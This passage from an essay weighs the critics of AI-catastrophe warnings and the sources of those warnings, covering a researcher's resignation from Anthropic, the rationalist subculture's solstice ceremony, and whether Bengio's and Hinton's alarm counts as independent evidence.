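The critics have had trouble with peer review too. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that several of its papers had struggled to get published, partly because earlier reviewers thought them too negative about the field. So the contributors reviewed one another's drafts, a process Metcalf called supportive and was proud of. It may well have improved the papers, but reviewers who already shared the contributors' outlook were less likely to raise the objections that Brennan later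 made.

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, reached a wider audience with his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He treats superintelligence, immortality and cities on Mars as parts of one ideology of technological salvation, which he says appeals to billionaires because it makes the growth of their companies look like a moral duty. Like Gebru and Torres, he explains why people find the story attractive. He also tries to refute it by arguing that many of the promised technologies are scientifically implausible. These objections have to be judged separately, because what he says about radiation and poisonous soil on Mars has no bearing on AGI.

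### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a large model acquires most of its abilities. He wrote in a post that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. The blogger Ian Duncan (2026) reports in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that the post had more than a hundred million views within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, confirmed that he and his colleagues believed this and put the chance of it happening within ten years above one in ten. More than two dozen members of Congress called for action, and Elon Musk described the affair as a psy-op.

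Coxon was a good witness to what his colleagues believed. He also gave up his shares by leaving two months before they were due to vest, which makes it hard to dismiss the letter as advertising. But his account does not settle whether his colleagues were right. Duncan argues that people need to understand who is giving the warning to judge how serious it is. He says the loudest voices come from a 25-year-old internet subculture whose alumni now staff the laboratories, the safety institutes and the foundations, and he ends his essay by asking who checks the people doing the checking.

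Duncan describes the rationalists' winter solstice ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, which drew nearly 500 people, some of them employees of AI organisations, to a music hall. A choir of 28 sang, and the chandeliers went out one by one. At the darkest point Raymond Arnold, who had created the event for nineteen friends in 2011, told the audience, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 per cent. An evening like that could help keep a belief alive. It could also simply be how frightened people comfort one another, and they would need comfort at least as much if their belief were true.

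Duncan's question still matters when counting believers. If AI companies recruit many of their safety staff from people the argument has already convinced, as in the example of the 1,000 students, then agreement among those staff is weaker evidence than the same agreement among engineers hired for other reasons. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so that kind of hiring is less likely to explain his alarm. But he had also spent three years among people who took the danger seriously, and he may have partly absorbed his view from them.

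The usual reply is that alarm has spread well beyond the subculture. The deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did not come out of SL4 or LessWrong, so the community's group houses, fan fiction and solstice songs do not explain why they are worried. Silva and Oduro, who regret this spread, quote Hinton as saying that digital intelligence replacing us is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Bengio publicly changed his mind in 2023, after ChatGPT led him to think that human-level AI might be much closer than he had expected.

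Someone who favours such an account could answer that Bengio met the argument in a form the community had given it, since Bostrom's version was familiar throughout the field by the time Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in 2023. But people are usually persuaded by arguments that somebody else thought of first, and the weight of their agreement depends on whether they were competent to judge the argument and free to reject it. Bengio's agreement doesn't prove the conclusion, but he understood the technology far better than most of the argument's originators, and he had a lifetime's work to lose by concluding that it might end in disaster.
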